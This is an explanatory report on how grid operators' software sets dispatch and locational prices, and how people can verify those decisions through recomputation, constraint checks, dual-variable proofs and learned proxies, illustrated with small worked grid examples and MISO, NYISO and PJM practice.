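# Automated dispatch and pricing in electricity grids and supply chains, and what people can still check

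## What these systems decide and what checking a decision means

Automated dispatch is the use of software to decide what each plant, battery, vehicle or driver in a large physical system does in each interval. The instruction itself is called dispatch. On a power grid, programs set how much each power station produces over the coming minutes and the price of electricity at each location. In supply chains, related programs choose how much stock a warehouse orders, which driver carries a load and what the driver earns for it.

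Few of these instructions start with a person. ISO New England runs the grid and the wholesale power market of six US states. Its article *Who decides where New England’s electricity comes from?* (2026) explains that software, not employees, selects which power plants run, based on offers from their owners. Engineers call an organization like this a system operator. In this report, "operator" alone means a person in a control room, warehouse or planning office who supervises the software and may override it (replace its decision with another).

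### Why a grid must stay in balance

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates these markets in the United States. FERC explains in *What is ISO New England and what does it do?* that the electricity coming onto a grid must equal the electricity in use at every moment. The wires hold no useful reserve. Batteries and reservoirs do store energy, but a person or an automated system has to dispatch them too.

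A grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand are balanced. On a large alternating-current grid, the conventional generators all rotate in step. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, compares the whole grid to a single machine in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). Frequency is that machine's speed in cycles per second, or hertz, and the target in North America is normally 60. The machine speeds up slightly when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short.

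Small mismatches between supply and demand occur all the time and partly correct themselves, since many electric motors draw less power as they slow. The sudden loss of a power station is a bigger shock, which according to NERC happens somewhere every day. In the first seconds, energy from the heavy rotating parts of the remaining generators slows the fall in frequency. Governors, which are devices at each plant that sense the local frequency, then raise or lower output, much as cruise control does in a car. They stop the fall, and slower controls bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Without governors, the frequency would keep dropping until demand had shrunk to match the remaining supply, and NERC warns that this could end in cascading outages or a complete collapse. As a backup, relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds.

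### From the day before to the last second

Several programs make these decisions in sequence. Grid operators first decide which power plants to switch on, a step called unit commitment. They do this hours or a day ahead because large plants take a long time to start, as FERC notes in *RTO in America*. *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine at MISO, the system operator for much of the central United States. At 10 a.m., MISO runs a calculation that decides whether each generator will be on or off for each hour of the following day, and it posts the results at about 1 p.m. MISO makes about 99% of its commitment decisions at this stage.

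During the day itself, economic dispatch software calculates every five minutes how much each running plant should produce to keep costs as low as possible within the network's limits. It uses the commitments from the day before, the owners' offers, the latest forecasts of demand and wind, and the measured state of the grid. The calculation has to finish in well under a minute for the result to be usable.

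Between runs of economic dispatch, a simpler mechanism called automatic generation control takes measurements every two to six seconds and uses a formula to direct certain plants to raise or lower their output. In an example from NERC, an area has arranged to import 300 megawatts (MW) but is drawing 310, so matching its schedule would require it to produce 10 MW more. The frequency is slightly high, at 60.01 hertz, so the formula subtracts 5 MW to help the wider grid. The area should therefore produce 5 MW more, even though the grid as a whole has too much power. NERC concedes that this may look counterintuitive. Anyone can check the calculation on paper, but not before the next measurements arrive.

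Governors are faster still, acting in milliseconds to seconds without waiting for a signal from the control room. Operators are left to supervise and handle exceptions. In New England, they send electronic or spoken instructions to hundreds of plants and other participants, watch the reserves and coordinate repairs, according to ISO New England's *Operate the Power System*.

### The same decisions in a supply chain

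A retailer or manufacturer makes a similar sequence of decisions. It decides how much to order weeks or months ahead, because goods take time to make and ship. It then decides whether to hold them in one central warehouse, which pools the risk of a bad forecast, or close to customers, which shortens delivery. Finally, each load needs a vehicle and a driver, and the trip needs a price, sometimes within minutes.

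The main difference between supply chains and grids is that supply chains hold stock. A warehouse can absorb mistakes that a power line cannot, so a bad order sets off no alarm. It shows up weeks later as an empty shelf or a pile of unwanted goods, by which time several other causes may have contributed. The number of decisions makes checking difficult more than their speed does. If a chain has 200 shops that each carry 10,000 products, one round of ordering involves two million quantities, and a planner who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 5,500 hours. Physics limits what a grid can do, while an order has to respect minimum quantities, truck capacity, drivers' legal working hours and the supplier's contract.

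### Four kinds of software under one name

People apply the label AI to at least four kinds of software in this field, and much confusion follows.

An optimisation solver takes a goal (usually the lowest cost), a list of limits and the current inputs, and searches for the values that best meet the goal within those limits. MISO's five-minute dispatch is a linear programme, meaning its costs and limits are weighted sums of the unknown quantities. The solver does not learn from data, so the same inputs will give the same result next year, except that it may choose differently between equally good answers.

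Forecasting models usually learn from past records, such as temperature and hour of day paired with the demand that followed. Training typically adjusts the model until its predictions fit those records. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, the system operator for most of Texas, presents better forecasts as one use of machine learning in running a grid. The forecast is an input to the solver that decides dispatch, so any error in the forecast enters that calculation too.

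Reinforcement learning produces something closer to a decision-maker. The system isn't given the right answers in advance. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually builds a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. For a power grid, this trial and error has to take place in a simulator, so the policy can reflect the real grid only as well as the simulator does.

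The newest of these systems is the language-model agent, a program in which a large language model reads a description of the situation and chooses an action, such as how much to order. The model has also learned from data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of which may have nothing to do with warehouses.

Legal definitions do not make the boundary much clearer. The European Commission's non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, but a few paragraphs later it excludes systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. This makes optimisation proxies hard to classify. These are trained models that predict the answer a solver would give, much faster than the solver. They learn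 from data, but their purpose is to speed up an established calculation. Chen and colleagues built one for dispatch, to help judge risk rather than to replace the solver, and they point out that such predictions are not guaranteed to respect the limits of the original problem. How the software reached a decision matters more to someone checking it than whether a regulator would call the software AI.

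### Three ways to check a decision

Checking a decision can mean three things. Recomputation means solving the same problem again independently and comparing the answers. A constraint check tests only whether the decision breaks any physical or contractual limit, not whether a better decision existed. An explanation must show why the system made this decision rather than another, well enough for a person to predict what the system would do if the facts changed.

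An invented but ordinary case shows how much these differ. A city needs 500 MW. Plant A, outside the city, can produce 600 MW and offers its power at $30 per megawatt-hour. Plant B, inside the city, can produce 300 MW and offers its power at $50. Two identical lines connect plant A to the city, and each can carry 350 MW. The operator's screen shows an instruction for plant B to produce 150 MW.

Plant B runs at 150 MW because of a safety rule, even though plant A is cheaper and could supply the whole city. This raises the bill from $15,000 to $18,000 an hour. Grids have to survive the loss of any single component. If one line failed, the other would have to carry everything plant A was sending, so plant A may send no more than 350 MW. ISO New England explains publicly that more expensive plants sometimes have to run to keep the grid reliable.

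The table sets the correct dispatch beside two faulty ones.

| Plant A | Plant B | Cost per hour | Flow on the surviving line if one fails | Constraint check | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 MW | 150 MW | $18,000 | 350 MW | passes | passes |
| 300 MW | 200 MW | $19,000 | 300 MW | passes | fails |
| 400 MW | 100 MW | $17,000 | 400 MW, an overload | fails | fails |

The 300/200 dispatch is safe but wastes $1,000 an hour, and no constraint check can detect that waste. The 400/100 dispatch is cheaper than the correct one, and its meter readings are all normal because each line carries only 200 MW until something breaks. Detecting the risk requires calculating what would happen if a component failed. System operators use software for this. ISO New England simulates the loss of each of thousands of components every few minutes.

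Even when the instruction "produce 150 MW" is correct, it does not explain the decision, because it gives no reason. A usable explanation would be that plant B supplies whatever the city needs beyond the 350 MW that one line could carry alone. From this, an operator can predict that plant B would produce 140 MW if the line could carry 10 MW more. A vaguer explanation, that plant B runs to protect the city against a line failure, would sound just as good for the wasteful dispatch, although that protection requires only 150 of the 200 MW plant B produces there. The same caution applies to the fluent reasons a language-model agent attaches to every order it places.

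Recomputation cannot detect errors in the inputs, because it uses the same ones. If the forecast is 500 MW but the city needs 540 MW, the original solver and the one used to check it will both schedule 40 MW too little.

### Why intuition falls behind

Experienced operators normally check a decision by recognising the situation rather than by calculating. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, which is an insider's account, not an experiment, from RTE, the French system operator where they work. Beginners reason slowly and can miss new information while they concentrate. Experts quickly see what a situation calls for, then test the remedy in a simulator, largely by hand. By their account, this intuition depends on situations that recur. Learning an unfamiliar part of the grid can take months, and they expect that remedies which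 used to work may fail as renewable generation changes the pattern of flows, even within a year.

This kind of judgement falls behind partly because people have too little time. In five minutes, a person can question one or two instructions out of hundreds, but has no time to question control signals that arrive every few seconds.

The number of variables is another problem, and more time would not solve it. Chen and colleagues replicated MISO's procedure on a model of the French grid with 6,708 connection points, 8,965 lines and transformers, and 1,890 generators. Of the generators, 713 are conventional units that can be on or off, so the number of possible combinations has 215 digits. Their calculation produced 5,380 different on/off patterns over the 8,760 hours of 2018, so an operator will often face an unfamiliar one. On 16 days in January, the pattern changed every hour.

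Both difficulties predate machine learning. Engineers solved economic dispatch by hand before they had digital computers, according to Texas A&M University's *Lecture 21* (2022), but the problem became too complex for that decades ago. The French engineer Carpentier formulated the full alternating-current version in 1962. Fifty years later, according to FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, nobody had a fast and robust way to solve it, so system operators solved an approximation every five minutes. FERC thought a good method might save tens of billions of dollars a year. The approximation also limits what recomputation can prove, because a second solver using the same simplified equations can confirm the arithmetic but not how well those equations describe the physical grid.

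The remaining reason is that outcomes depend on other automated systems. A mild form of this is old too, since governors at different plants have always reacted to the same frequency, and NERC warns that very fast responses can make machines oscillate against each other. But engineers choose a governor's settings and can look them up. Plant B's offer of $50 may come from an autobidder, software that builds and submits market bids under settings its owner chose, and the control room ordinarily can't see those settings. If the offer rises to $500, the city still needs 150 MW that only plant B can deliver, so unless a market rule caps the offer, the solver issues exactly the same instruction. The instruction breaks no limit, a second solver confirms it, and the explanation about the line is still true. The only change is that the locational price, the cost of one more megawatt-hour in the city,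 rises tenfold.

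## How a grid operator's software sets dispatch and prices

A single calculation produces both dispatch instructions and locational prices, and it can only use power plants that are already running. The software therefore starts with unit commitment. *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) defines this as finding a schedule that meets forecast demand at the lowest total production cost. The schedule sets whether each plant is on or off and how much it produces, subject to the physics of the network and the mechanical limits of the plants.

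### Choosing which plants to switch on

PS-Wiki's *Security Constrained Unit Commitment* (2026) quotes the list of inputs from the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) manual. The inputs include owners' offers for starting each plant and generating with it, the plant's current status, its minimum and maximum output, and how long it must stay on once started or off once stopped. They also include reserve requirements, line limits and line maintenance schedules.

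A large plant might be able to run at 200 to 600 MW or shut down, but not run at 50 MW. The software therefore gives each plant a variable for each hour, which is 0 if the plant is off and 1 if it is on. These variables make the calculation a mixed-integer linear programme, which is much harder to solve than a plain linear programme because the solver cannot move smoothly from one schedule to a slightly better one.

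Most of the problem's size comes from the N-1 requirement, which is that the grid must keep working after the loss of any one component. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Machine Learning for Expediting Security Constraint Unit Commitment Solution*, write this as a limit on every line in every hour, both for normal conditions and for each possible failure. The model of the French grid mentioned earlier has 8,965 lines and transformers, which makes about 80 million pairs of failed and surviving components per hour.

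No system operator puts all of these into the solver. Operators usually solve the problem with a few of them, look for violations, add the limits that the schedule broke and solve again. *Two-Stage Security Constraint Screening for Scalable SCUC Computation* (Varghese, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NYISO's version. After each solution, a second program simulates the failures with the full alternating-current equations and converts every overload or voltage problem into a new linear constraint. The loop ends when no violations remain. New York also guards against some pairs of components failing at once.

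### The dispatch problem written out

Once the on/off decisions are fixed, only the outputs remain, and economic dispatch becomes a linear programme. In its simplest form, with one plant at each node (connection point) of the network, it looks like this:

| Part | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | minimise Σ cᵢgᵢ | each plant's offer price times its output, added up |
| Power balance | gᵢ − dᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ | what node i produces beyond its own demand leaves over its lines |
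| Physics | fᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ) | the flow depends on the difference in voltage angle between the two ends |
| Line limits | −Fᵢⱼ ≤ fᵢⱼ ≤ Fᵢⱼ | no line carries more than its rating in either direction |
| Plant limits | mᵢ ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ | each plant stays between its lowest and highest output |

The voltage angle θ measures how far the alternating voltage at one node is ahead of the voltage at another, and b measures how readily a line carries power. Engineers call this the DC approximation because the equations resemble those of a direct-current circuit. It treats voltage levels as constant, which makes the flows linear. For N-1 security, the software repeats the line limits for each failure it considers, using flows recalculated for the network without the failed component.

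Each constraint in a linear programme has a dual variable, which is the change in the lowest achievable cost per unit change in the constraint. The locational price at a node is the dual variable of that node's balance constraint, or the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. The dual variable of a line limit is the line's shadow price, the saving from one more megawatt of capacity. An offer therefore affects the price only through its effect on total cost.

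### A price above every offer

Three identical lines join nodes A, B and C. The plant at A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour and the plant at B at $50. Customers at C use 150 MW. Line A–C can carry 80 MW, and the other two lines have spare capacity.

Power from A can reach C directly or through B. The route through B has two lines in a row, so it has twice the opposition to the flow. As a result, two thirds of A's output takes the direct line and one third goes through B. Similarly, one third of B's output goes through A on its way to C. The flow on line A–C is therefore two thirds of A's output plus one third of B's.

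If A supplied everything, the line would carry 100 MW, which is 20 MW over its limit. Moving one megawatt of production from A to B reduces the line's flow by a third of a megawatt, so 60 MW of production has to move to B. A then produces 90 MW and B produces 60 MW. This costs $4,800 an hour, compared with $3,000 if the line had no limit.

Now demand at C rises by 1 MW. Neither plant can meet it alone, because any extra output from either one would overload line A–C. Instead, A has to produce 1 MW less, which frees two thirds of a megawatt on the line, and B has to produce 2 MW more, which uses the freed capacity. An operator would therefore see the cheapest plant on the system reduce its output as demand rose. Over an hour, the extra power from B costs $100 and the reduction at A saves $20, so the price at C is $80 per megawatt-hour, although neither plant offered power above $50.

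The price can also jump. Below 120 MW of demand, A can supply C alone. Just above that level the line is full.

| Demand at C | Plant A | Plant B | Flow on A–C | Production cost per hour | Price at C | Customers pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 MW | 119 MW | 0 MW | 79.3 MW | $2,380 | $20 | $2,380 |
| 121 MW | 119 MW | 2 MW | 80 MW | $2,480 | $80 | $9,680 |
| 150 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW | 80 MW | $4,800 | $80 | $12,000 |

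Two more megawatts of demand add $100 to the cost of production and $7,300 to what customers pay. The plants receive only $100 of the increase, since the price at A is still $20 and only the price at B has risen to $80. The remaining $7,200 is congestion revenue, which US markets mostly pass on to holders of financial rights to the line. At exactly 120 MW, any price at B between $20 and $80 is a valid dual variable, so two correct programs could issue the same instructions and post different prices.

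Adding a safety rule has an equally odd effect. Suppose the dispatch must also survive the loss of line A–B. A's whole output would then flow over line A–C, so A may produce no more than 80 MW, and B has to produce 70. The cost rises to $5,100 an hour, yet the price at C falls from $80 to $50. B can now supply the next megawatt by itself, because line A–C is no longer full in normal operation. (Surviving the loss of B–C as well would take a stronger line or less demand, since no dispatch can push 150 MW through A–C.)

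### Proving that a dispatch is the cheapest

These results look wrong to most people at first, but they are easy to check. In the 150 MW case, 80 MW flows from A to C, 10 MW from A to B and 70 MW from B to C, and no limit is broken. The flows out of A add up to its 90 MW, the flows into C add up to 150 MW, and the flows on the two legs of the longer route add up to the flow on the direct line, as the physics of three identical lines requires.

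A constraint check of this kind leaves open whether a cheaper dispatch exists. The dual variables settle that. One more megawatt of capacity on line A–C would let A produce 3 MW more and B 3 MW less, which saves $90, so the line's shadow price is $90. With that number and the price at C, the cost of any dispatch can be rewritten:

20 × A + 50 × B = 80 × (A + B) − 90 × (⅔A + ⅓B)

The first bracket is total production, which must equal 150 MW. The second is the flow on line A–C. Every dispatch that serves C therefore costs $12,000 minus $90 for each megawatt on that line. Since the line can carry at most 80 MW, no dispatch can cost less than $4,800. The 90/60 dispatch costs $4,800, so anyone can confirm that it is optimal without knowing how the solver found it.

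The same floor also limits how much a worse dispatch could waste. If the software had returned 80 MW from A and 70 MW from B with no safety rule to justify it, the cost would be $5,100, and a checker would know that the dispatch wastes at most $300 an hour. This difference between a proposed solution's cost and a proven floor is called the optimality gap. Finding the best dispatch on a real network takes specialised software, but a person can check a floor with little more than multiplication and addition.

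Dual variables also provide much of the information needed for an explanation, because they predict what would happen if the facts changed. Raising the limit of line A–C to 85 MW would save 5 × $90, or $450 an hour. The prediction holds up to 100 MW, at which point A can serve C alone and the price drops to $20. When several lines are full, a node's price contains one term for each of them, so a person can see how much each line contributes.

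### Problem sizes and time limits

Varghese and colleagues at NYISO report that the operator's day-ahead model schedules 24 hourly intervals. A prototype with more detailed rules for reserves had 179,392 constraints on average, including 1,920 security constraints from the failure simulations. One run took 1,667 seconds. The solver took 256 of those seconds, and handling data took most of the rest.

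They then removed security constraints that they could prove were redundant. For each line limit, a small linear programme finds the most power the line could carry under the other limits. If that flow is below the line's rating, no feasible schedule can overload the line, so the limit can be removed. This eliminated 81% of the security constraints and cut the average run to 407 seconds, with the same cost within the solver's tolerance. To test the filter on the model NYISO uses today, they solved 30 day-ahead cases from 2025 with and without it, and every filtered solution passed the failure simulations. The proof covers only the DC approximation, so the alternating-current check remains the last safeguard.

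MISO works on a larger scale. Curran (2026), in *Regional View of Reliability, Load Growth and MISO’s 2026 Priorities*, reports about 2,000 generating units, 79,000 miles of transmission line and more than $53 billion in market transactions in 2025. Academic studies rarely reach that size. *A Fast Relax-and-Round Approach to Unit Commitment* (2026) cites a survey in which most studies used between 10 and 200 units.

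MISO solves the commitment problem several times. Barry, Chatzos and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Control and Optimization for High-Renewable Power Grids*, list the stages and their time limits:

| Calculation | When it runs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | once, the day before | 20 minutes |
| Reliability commitment | after the day-ahead market, using MISO's own forecasts | 40 minutes |
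| Look-ahead commitment | every 15 minutes, covering the next three hours | 10 minutes |
| Economic dispatch | every 5 minutes | 2 minutes |

The second stage exists because the day-ahead market clears the demand that buyers bid for, which may differ from the amount they use. On 30 March 2022, the cleared demand was below MISO's forecast by 4% on average and by as much as 5,000 MW.

Full recomputation is practical after the event. Simulating one day on an industrial-scale grid involves solving 288 dispatch problems and takes more than 15 minutes, according to Chen (2024) in *Synergizing Machine Learning and Optimization*. PJM, the system operator for a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, began running its new day-ahead software in parallel with the old one in June 2025, according to Fernandez (2025) in *Next Generation Energy Markets Update*. Commitments, dispatch and hourly prices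 were "very consistent", and the new program finished 7 to 10 minutes sooner. A set of fixes for defects was still due that September.

### Where the proof gets weaker

An outsider can confirm the cost floor in the three-node example from one list of prices because that problem is linear. With on/off decisions, the solver first lets plants be partly on, say 0.3 of a plant, and solves that easier problem. The resulting cost is a floor, since dropping a restriction can't make the best answer more expensive. The solver then splits the problem into one branch with a given plant on and another with it off, and repeats this for other plants. As it does so, the floor rises and the solver finds better schedules, which narrows the gap between the floor and the cost of the best schedule found. The final floor depends on every branch the solver explored or discarded, so an outsider must either trust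 the search or repeat it.

The search may also end early because it runs out of time. In 2019, Xavier and colleagues wrote that the industry standard was a gap of 0.1% within 30 minutes, but that system operators often stopped with a larger gap. They estimated that halving the 0.1% gap could save $200 million a year across a $400 billion market. Slides by Chen (2020) on MISO's day-ahead software show the same 0.1% target with a limit of 1,200 seconds. A small percentage of cases missed the target by a wide margin, mostly because of transmission constraints and purely financial bids. Without the transmission constraints, a case took about 100 seconds.

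A gap that is trivial for the system can be large for one participant. If a day's power costs $100 million to produce, a 0.1% gap is $100,000. Leaving a small plant off by mistake might add only $2,000 to the total, so the solver can meet its target without correcting the mistake. Chen (2020), a second set of slides on MISO, lists this as a known difficulty with small resources. Learned models that suggest a starting schedule can speed up the search, but they don't change this tolerance.

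On/off decisions can also leave the price below the cost of a plant that is running. For example, suppose a city needs 110 MW. Plant D can produce up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Plant E costs $50 per megawatt-hour and cannot run below 40 MW. The cheapest schedule runs E at 40 MW and D at 70 MW. One more megawatt would come from D, so the price is $20, and E loses $30 on every megawatt-hour it is scheduled to produce.

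System operators cover such losses with side payments, which they call uplift, make-whole payments or bid cost recovery. E would receive $1,200 an hour, which is not included in any locational price. PJM reduces these payments by calculating prices in a separate run, in which the costs of certain quick-starting plants count towards the price. If that raised the price to $50, E would cover its costs, but D would earn more by producing 100 MW than the 70 MW it was instructed to produce. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, argues in *PJM Fast Start Pricing* (2025) that lower side payments are not worth the loss of efficient prices. Anyone who wants to reproduce PJM's prices has to reproduce the pricing run as well as the dispatch.

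The costs that the software minimizes may differ from real costs. ERCOT's *Security Constrained Unit Commitment (SCUC)-Based Tool to Manage the Grid* (2025) explains that the Texas operator's reliability commitment sets the cost of energy above a plant's minimum output to almost zero. This keeps the software from ordering many plants on outside the market and disturbing real-time prices. A zero gap would prove that the schedule is cheapest under those artificial costs, but not that it is cheapest in dollars. ERCOT considers the simplification unsuitable for batteries, whose value lies in the energy they hold.

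A proof of optimality also covers only the period included in the calculation. The real-time market that ERCOT planned to launch at the end of 2025 optimizes one five-minute interval at a time. If a power station fails at 2 p.m. and batteries replace its output, the batteries may be empty by the evening peak, even though each five-minute dispatch was optimal. To prevent this, ERCOT would need to look about eight hours ahead, which it considers too slow to compute for now. The California system operator ran into performance problems when it tried to extend its look-ahead beyond a few hours. In a simulation of the French grid, Barry and colleagues found that looking one hour ahead cut costs by 1.35% over a year, but they assumed perfect forecasts. Large forecast errors could make the results worse than those from a shorter look-ahead.

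Finally, a certificate is reliable only if the program's equations are correct. In *Operations Research Meets AI*, Tang (2026) describes a simple scheduling method he wrote for a competition. UnitCommitment.jl, the package that had produced the competition's "optimal" solutions, rejected one of his schedules as infeasible. Tang narrowed the case down and found that the schedule was valid. The package used a constraint with inverted signs, copied from the published version of the survey by Knueven and colleagues. Running the package again would not have revealed the mistake, which mattered only for certain plants that can start in one interval and stop in the next. The package's maintainers have since corrected it.

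### What people change by hand

At MISO, human operators receive the dispatch, run further alternating-current studies and may adjust the targets, as Barry and colleagues describe. Operators can also add megawatts to the demand in the software or subtract them, an adjustment called an offset. They can use offsets to correct for errors like the one on 10 March 2025, when the wind forecast was too high, solar output was falling, and MISO's dispatch ran out of plants that could increase output fast enough.

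Potomac Economics, MISO's independent market monitor, reviewed the episode in its *IMM Quarterly Report Spring 2025* (2025). Offsets that matched actual conditions would have produced prices of $3,500 per megawatt-hour for 20 minutes, signaling a shortage. The operators chose lower offsets, which cut prices by roughly $3,000 and had a market impact of $71 million. MISO agreed that the choice was not ideal. Recomputing the prices would have confirmed them, because the offset was one of the inputs.

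Operators can also decline the software's recommendations. On 19 February 2025, a 30-minute reserve shortage pushed average prices to almost $1,900. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Winter 2025* (2025) attributes the shortage partly to forecast errors, but adds that it would have been smaller if MISO had accepted more of the plants its look-ahead software recommended.

An outsider with access to the software can quantify the effects of such judgements. After a 40-minute shortage on 25 September 2025, the monitor reran MISO's commitment and dispatch programs with a higher minimum for one type of reserve. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Fall 2025* (2025) reports that the software would have recommended more than 1,200 MW of additional plants, and that the duration and size of the shortage prices would have fallen by half. Rerunning the programs with one input changed tests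 a rule, while an ordinary rerun tests only the arithmetic.

When a line is overloaded, an operator can order particular plants to raise or lower their output, or can raise the penalty price that the software applies for exceeding the line's limit and let the software find the cheapest way to relieve the overload. Potomac Economics' *IMM Quarterly Report Winter 2024* (2024) found that MISO had cut its direct orders by 84% from the previous winter and doubled its use of penalty changes, with more efficient results. Penalty changes are also easier to trace, because they are inputs that anyone rerunning the case can copy, whereas a direct order has to be explained by the person who gave it.

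Many direct orders are routine. CAISO (2025), the California system operator, recorded 192,100 megawatt-hours of manual dispatch in March 2025, three times as much as in February, and half of it was for testing plants. But a manual order can distort later calculations. On 24 June 2025, ISO New England held a hydroelectric unit below its maximum to make room on a constrained line for another plant. Supplies were scarce at the time, and under the settlement rules the unit's owner was charged about $68,000 for underperforming. According to Troutman Energy Report, the owner got the money back only after ISO New England asked federal regulators to waive its own rules.

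## Learned models inside the dispatch calculation

A learned model can forecast the inputs to the dispatch calculation, guide the solver's search, predict the dispatch in the solver's place, or be trained on many grids at once in the hope that it will work on a new one. Each use leaves the solver less to do than the one before. System operators already rely on forecasts every day, but the evidence for the other uses comes mostly from offline tests on models of real grids.

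### Forecasts of demand, wind and sun

Learned models can use past records to forecast wind and solar output. Barry and colleagues describe forecasts of this output as an input to every market-clearing program. Their wind model for the MISO region also uses wind direction to determine which sites help predict which others. They forecast output for groups of wind farms, because a well-chosen group's output varies more smoothly than a single farm's, and then divide the forecast among the farms. But they wrote in 2022 that it was not clear which kind of model was most accurate for each time horizon.

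The solver still chooses the dispatch, but for the forecast demand. In the three-node example, the cheapest dispatch for 150 MW at C is 90 MW from plant A and 60 MW from plant B, which fills line A–C to its limit of 80 MW. If 150 MW was the forecast and customers use 156 MW, the dispatch still passes every constraint check against the forecast and is still provably the cheapest for it. But if A's governor supplies the extra 6 MW, the line carries 84 MW, and if B's does, the line carries 82 MW. The correct dispatch for 156 MW has A producing 6 MW less and B 12 MW more, which no governor would do by itself.

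In real time this lasts only minutes, because the next run of economic dispatch starts from fresh measurements. An error in the day-ahead forecast does more harm. If the forecast is 118 MW, A can serve C alone, so the commitment software leaves B off. If demand then reaches 150 MW and B needs six hours to start, every dispatch that serves C overloads the line.

One remedy is to plan for many possible days instead of one. Barry and colleagues generated scenarios of demand and renewable output and looked for the commitment with the lowest expected cost across them. Over a simulated year on the French grid, this cut the extra cost relative to perfect foresight from 11% to 3%. The web page of the project behind this work, RAMC's *Risk-Aware Market Clearing for Power Systems*, describes a pilot with MISO that would extend the look-ahead commitment from three hours to six.

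To detect a bad forecast, a person has to compare it with an independent forecast beforehand or with the meter readings afterwards.

### Suggestions to the solver

Planning for hundreds of scenarios requires solving the commitment problem many times, so speed matters. The least intrusive way to speed up the solver is a warm start, a predicted solution from which it begins its search. The solver can change any part of the prediction, so a bad one slows the search but does not make the answer worse. In *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) report speed-ups of 2 to 25 times in earlier work on warm starts.

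Predicting the active constraints, the limits that will restrict the schedule, is just as safe. The software starts with the predicted limits and still adds any others that the schedule breaks, so a missed limit only means another round of solving.

Park, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence-Aware Graph Neural Networks for Learning Reliability Assessment Commitments*, built a system called RACLEARN that predicts these constraints. They ran MISO's reliability commitment formulation on the French grid. They trained their graph neural network, a model that passes information between neighbouring points of a network, on about 9,000 solved day-ahead cases from one month and tested it on cases from the next. On average, 125 line limits were active. A simple rule, which assumes that lines that were full the day before will be full again, produced a list of 965 limits that included 82% of the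 active ones. RACLEARN's list of 410 limits included 91% of them.

RACLEARN also predicts which plants will be on, and here it takes decisions away from the solver. It repeats each prediction with about half of one layer of the network switched off at random. If the answer barely changes, RACLEARN counts the prediction as confident. It then fixes the most confident predictions and leaves the rest to the solver. The results for the day-ahead problem depend on how many it fixes:

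| Predictions fixed | Cases with a feasible schedule before repair | Solving time with repair | Average cost gap with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (solver alone) | 100% | 126 s | 0% |
| 30% | 100% | 48 s | 0.01% |
| 70% | 100% | 45 s | 0.06% |
| 90% | 90% | 39 s | 0.16% |
| 100% | 31% | 32 s | 0.77% |

In the last row, only 31% of the cases were feasible before repair, although 98% of the individual on/off predictions were correct. A day-ahead schedule contains thousands of these values, and one impossible sequence makes the whole schedule infeasible. Suppose a plant must run for at least four hours once started, and the model predicts on, on, off, on. The repair step finds the permitted schedule that differs from the prediction in the fewest hours, here by switching the third hour to on. This step is fast because it treats each plant separately.

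A schedule is "feasible" here if every plant can follow its instructions. The repair guarantees this, but the repaired schedule may still miss reserve requirements or exceed line limits, which MISO's formulation allows at a high penalty.

A speed-up of 2 to 4 times also changes little for a single run, because the solver alone needed about two minutes and MISO allows 40 minutes for this calculation. Park and colleagues want to use the time saved for finer intervals, longer horizons and multiple scenarios.

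Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, claims a larger gain. Its undated web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning*, reports that the laboratory's model solves the commitment problem about 12 times faster than conventional methods and that an early version succeeded in tests at MISO. The page does not identify the test system used for the 12-fold figure or report any effect on cost.

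More recent work has tried to predict the whole schedule. Tang describes the commitment competition in which he found the inverted signs in a solver package. The organisers gave participants 2,620 solved cases and scored their models on 504 new ones. A standard solver needed about 100 seconds per case, and the aim was to come close to its answer in about one second. Some learned models beat Tang's own conventional method, whose schedules cost about 10% more than the optimum. The main difficulty was producing feasible schedules, because repairing one part of a schedule could disturb another or make it more expensive. The competition also showed that a model trained to imitate a faulty solver package can learn its mistakes.

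### Predicting the dispatch itself

An optimisation proxy outputs the dispatch directly, without a search. Chen and colleagues built one for the French grid in 2021 that trains from scratch every day. The next day's commitments are known by noon. The software then generates 2,000 scenarios of demand and renewable output, solves the dispatch problem for each five-minute interval, and trains models on the solutions before midnight. Each model first predicts which plants will run at their minimum or maximum, then predicts the output of the others.

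On four days from 2018, the average error was 0.59% for medium-sized plants and 0.34% for large ones. For plants above 100 MW, it was between 0.5 and 2.5 MW, depending on the day. The solver took about 16 seconds per case, while the proxy handled 288 cases in 1.5 milliseconds. But part of the task was easy, since assuming that each plant would stay at the limit it was at five minutes earlier gave the right classification 98.3% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the model.

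An error of half a megawatt can break a line limit. Suppose a proxy sets plant A in the three-node example to 90.5 MW instead of 90, an error of 0.56%, and plant B to 59.5 MW so that output still matches demand. Line A–C then carries 80.17 MW, which is over its limit. This dispatch costs $4,785 an hour, $15 less than the true optimum, so a test that measured only cost would rate it as an improvement. An equal error in the other direction would break no limit but would cost $15 an hour more than the optimum.

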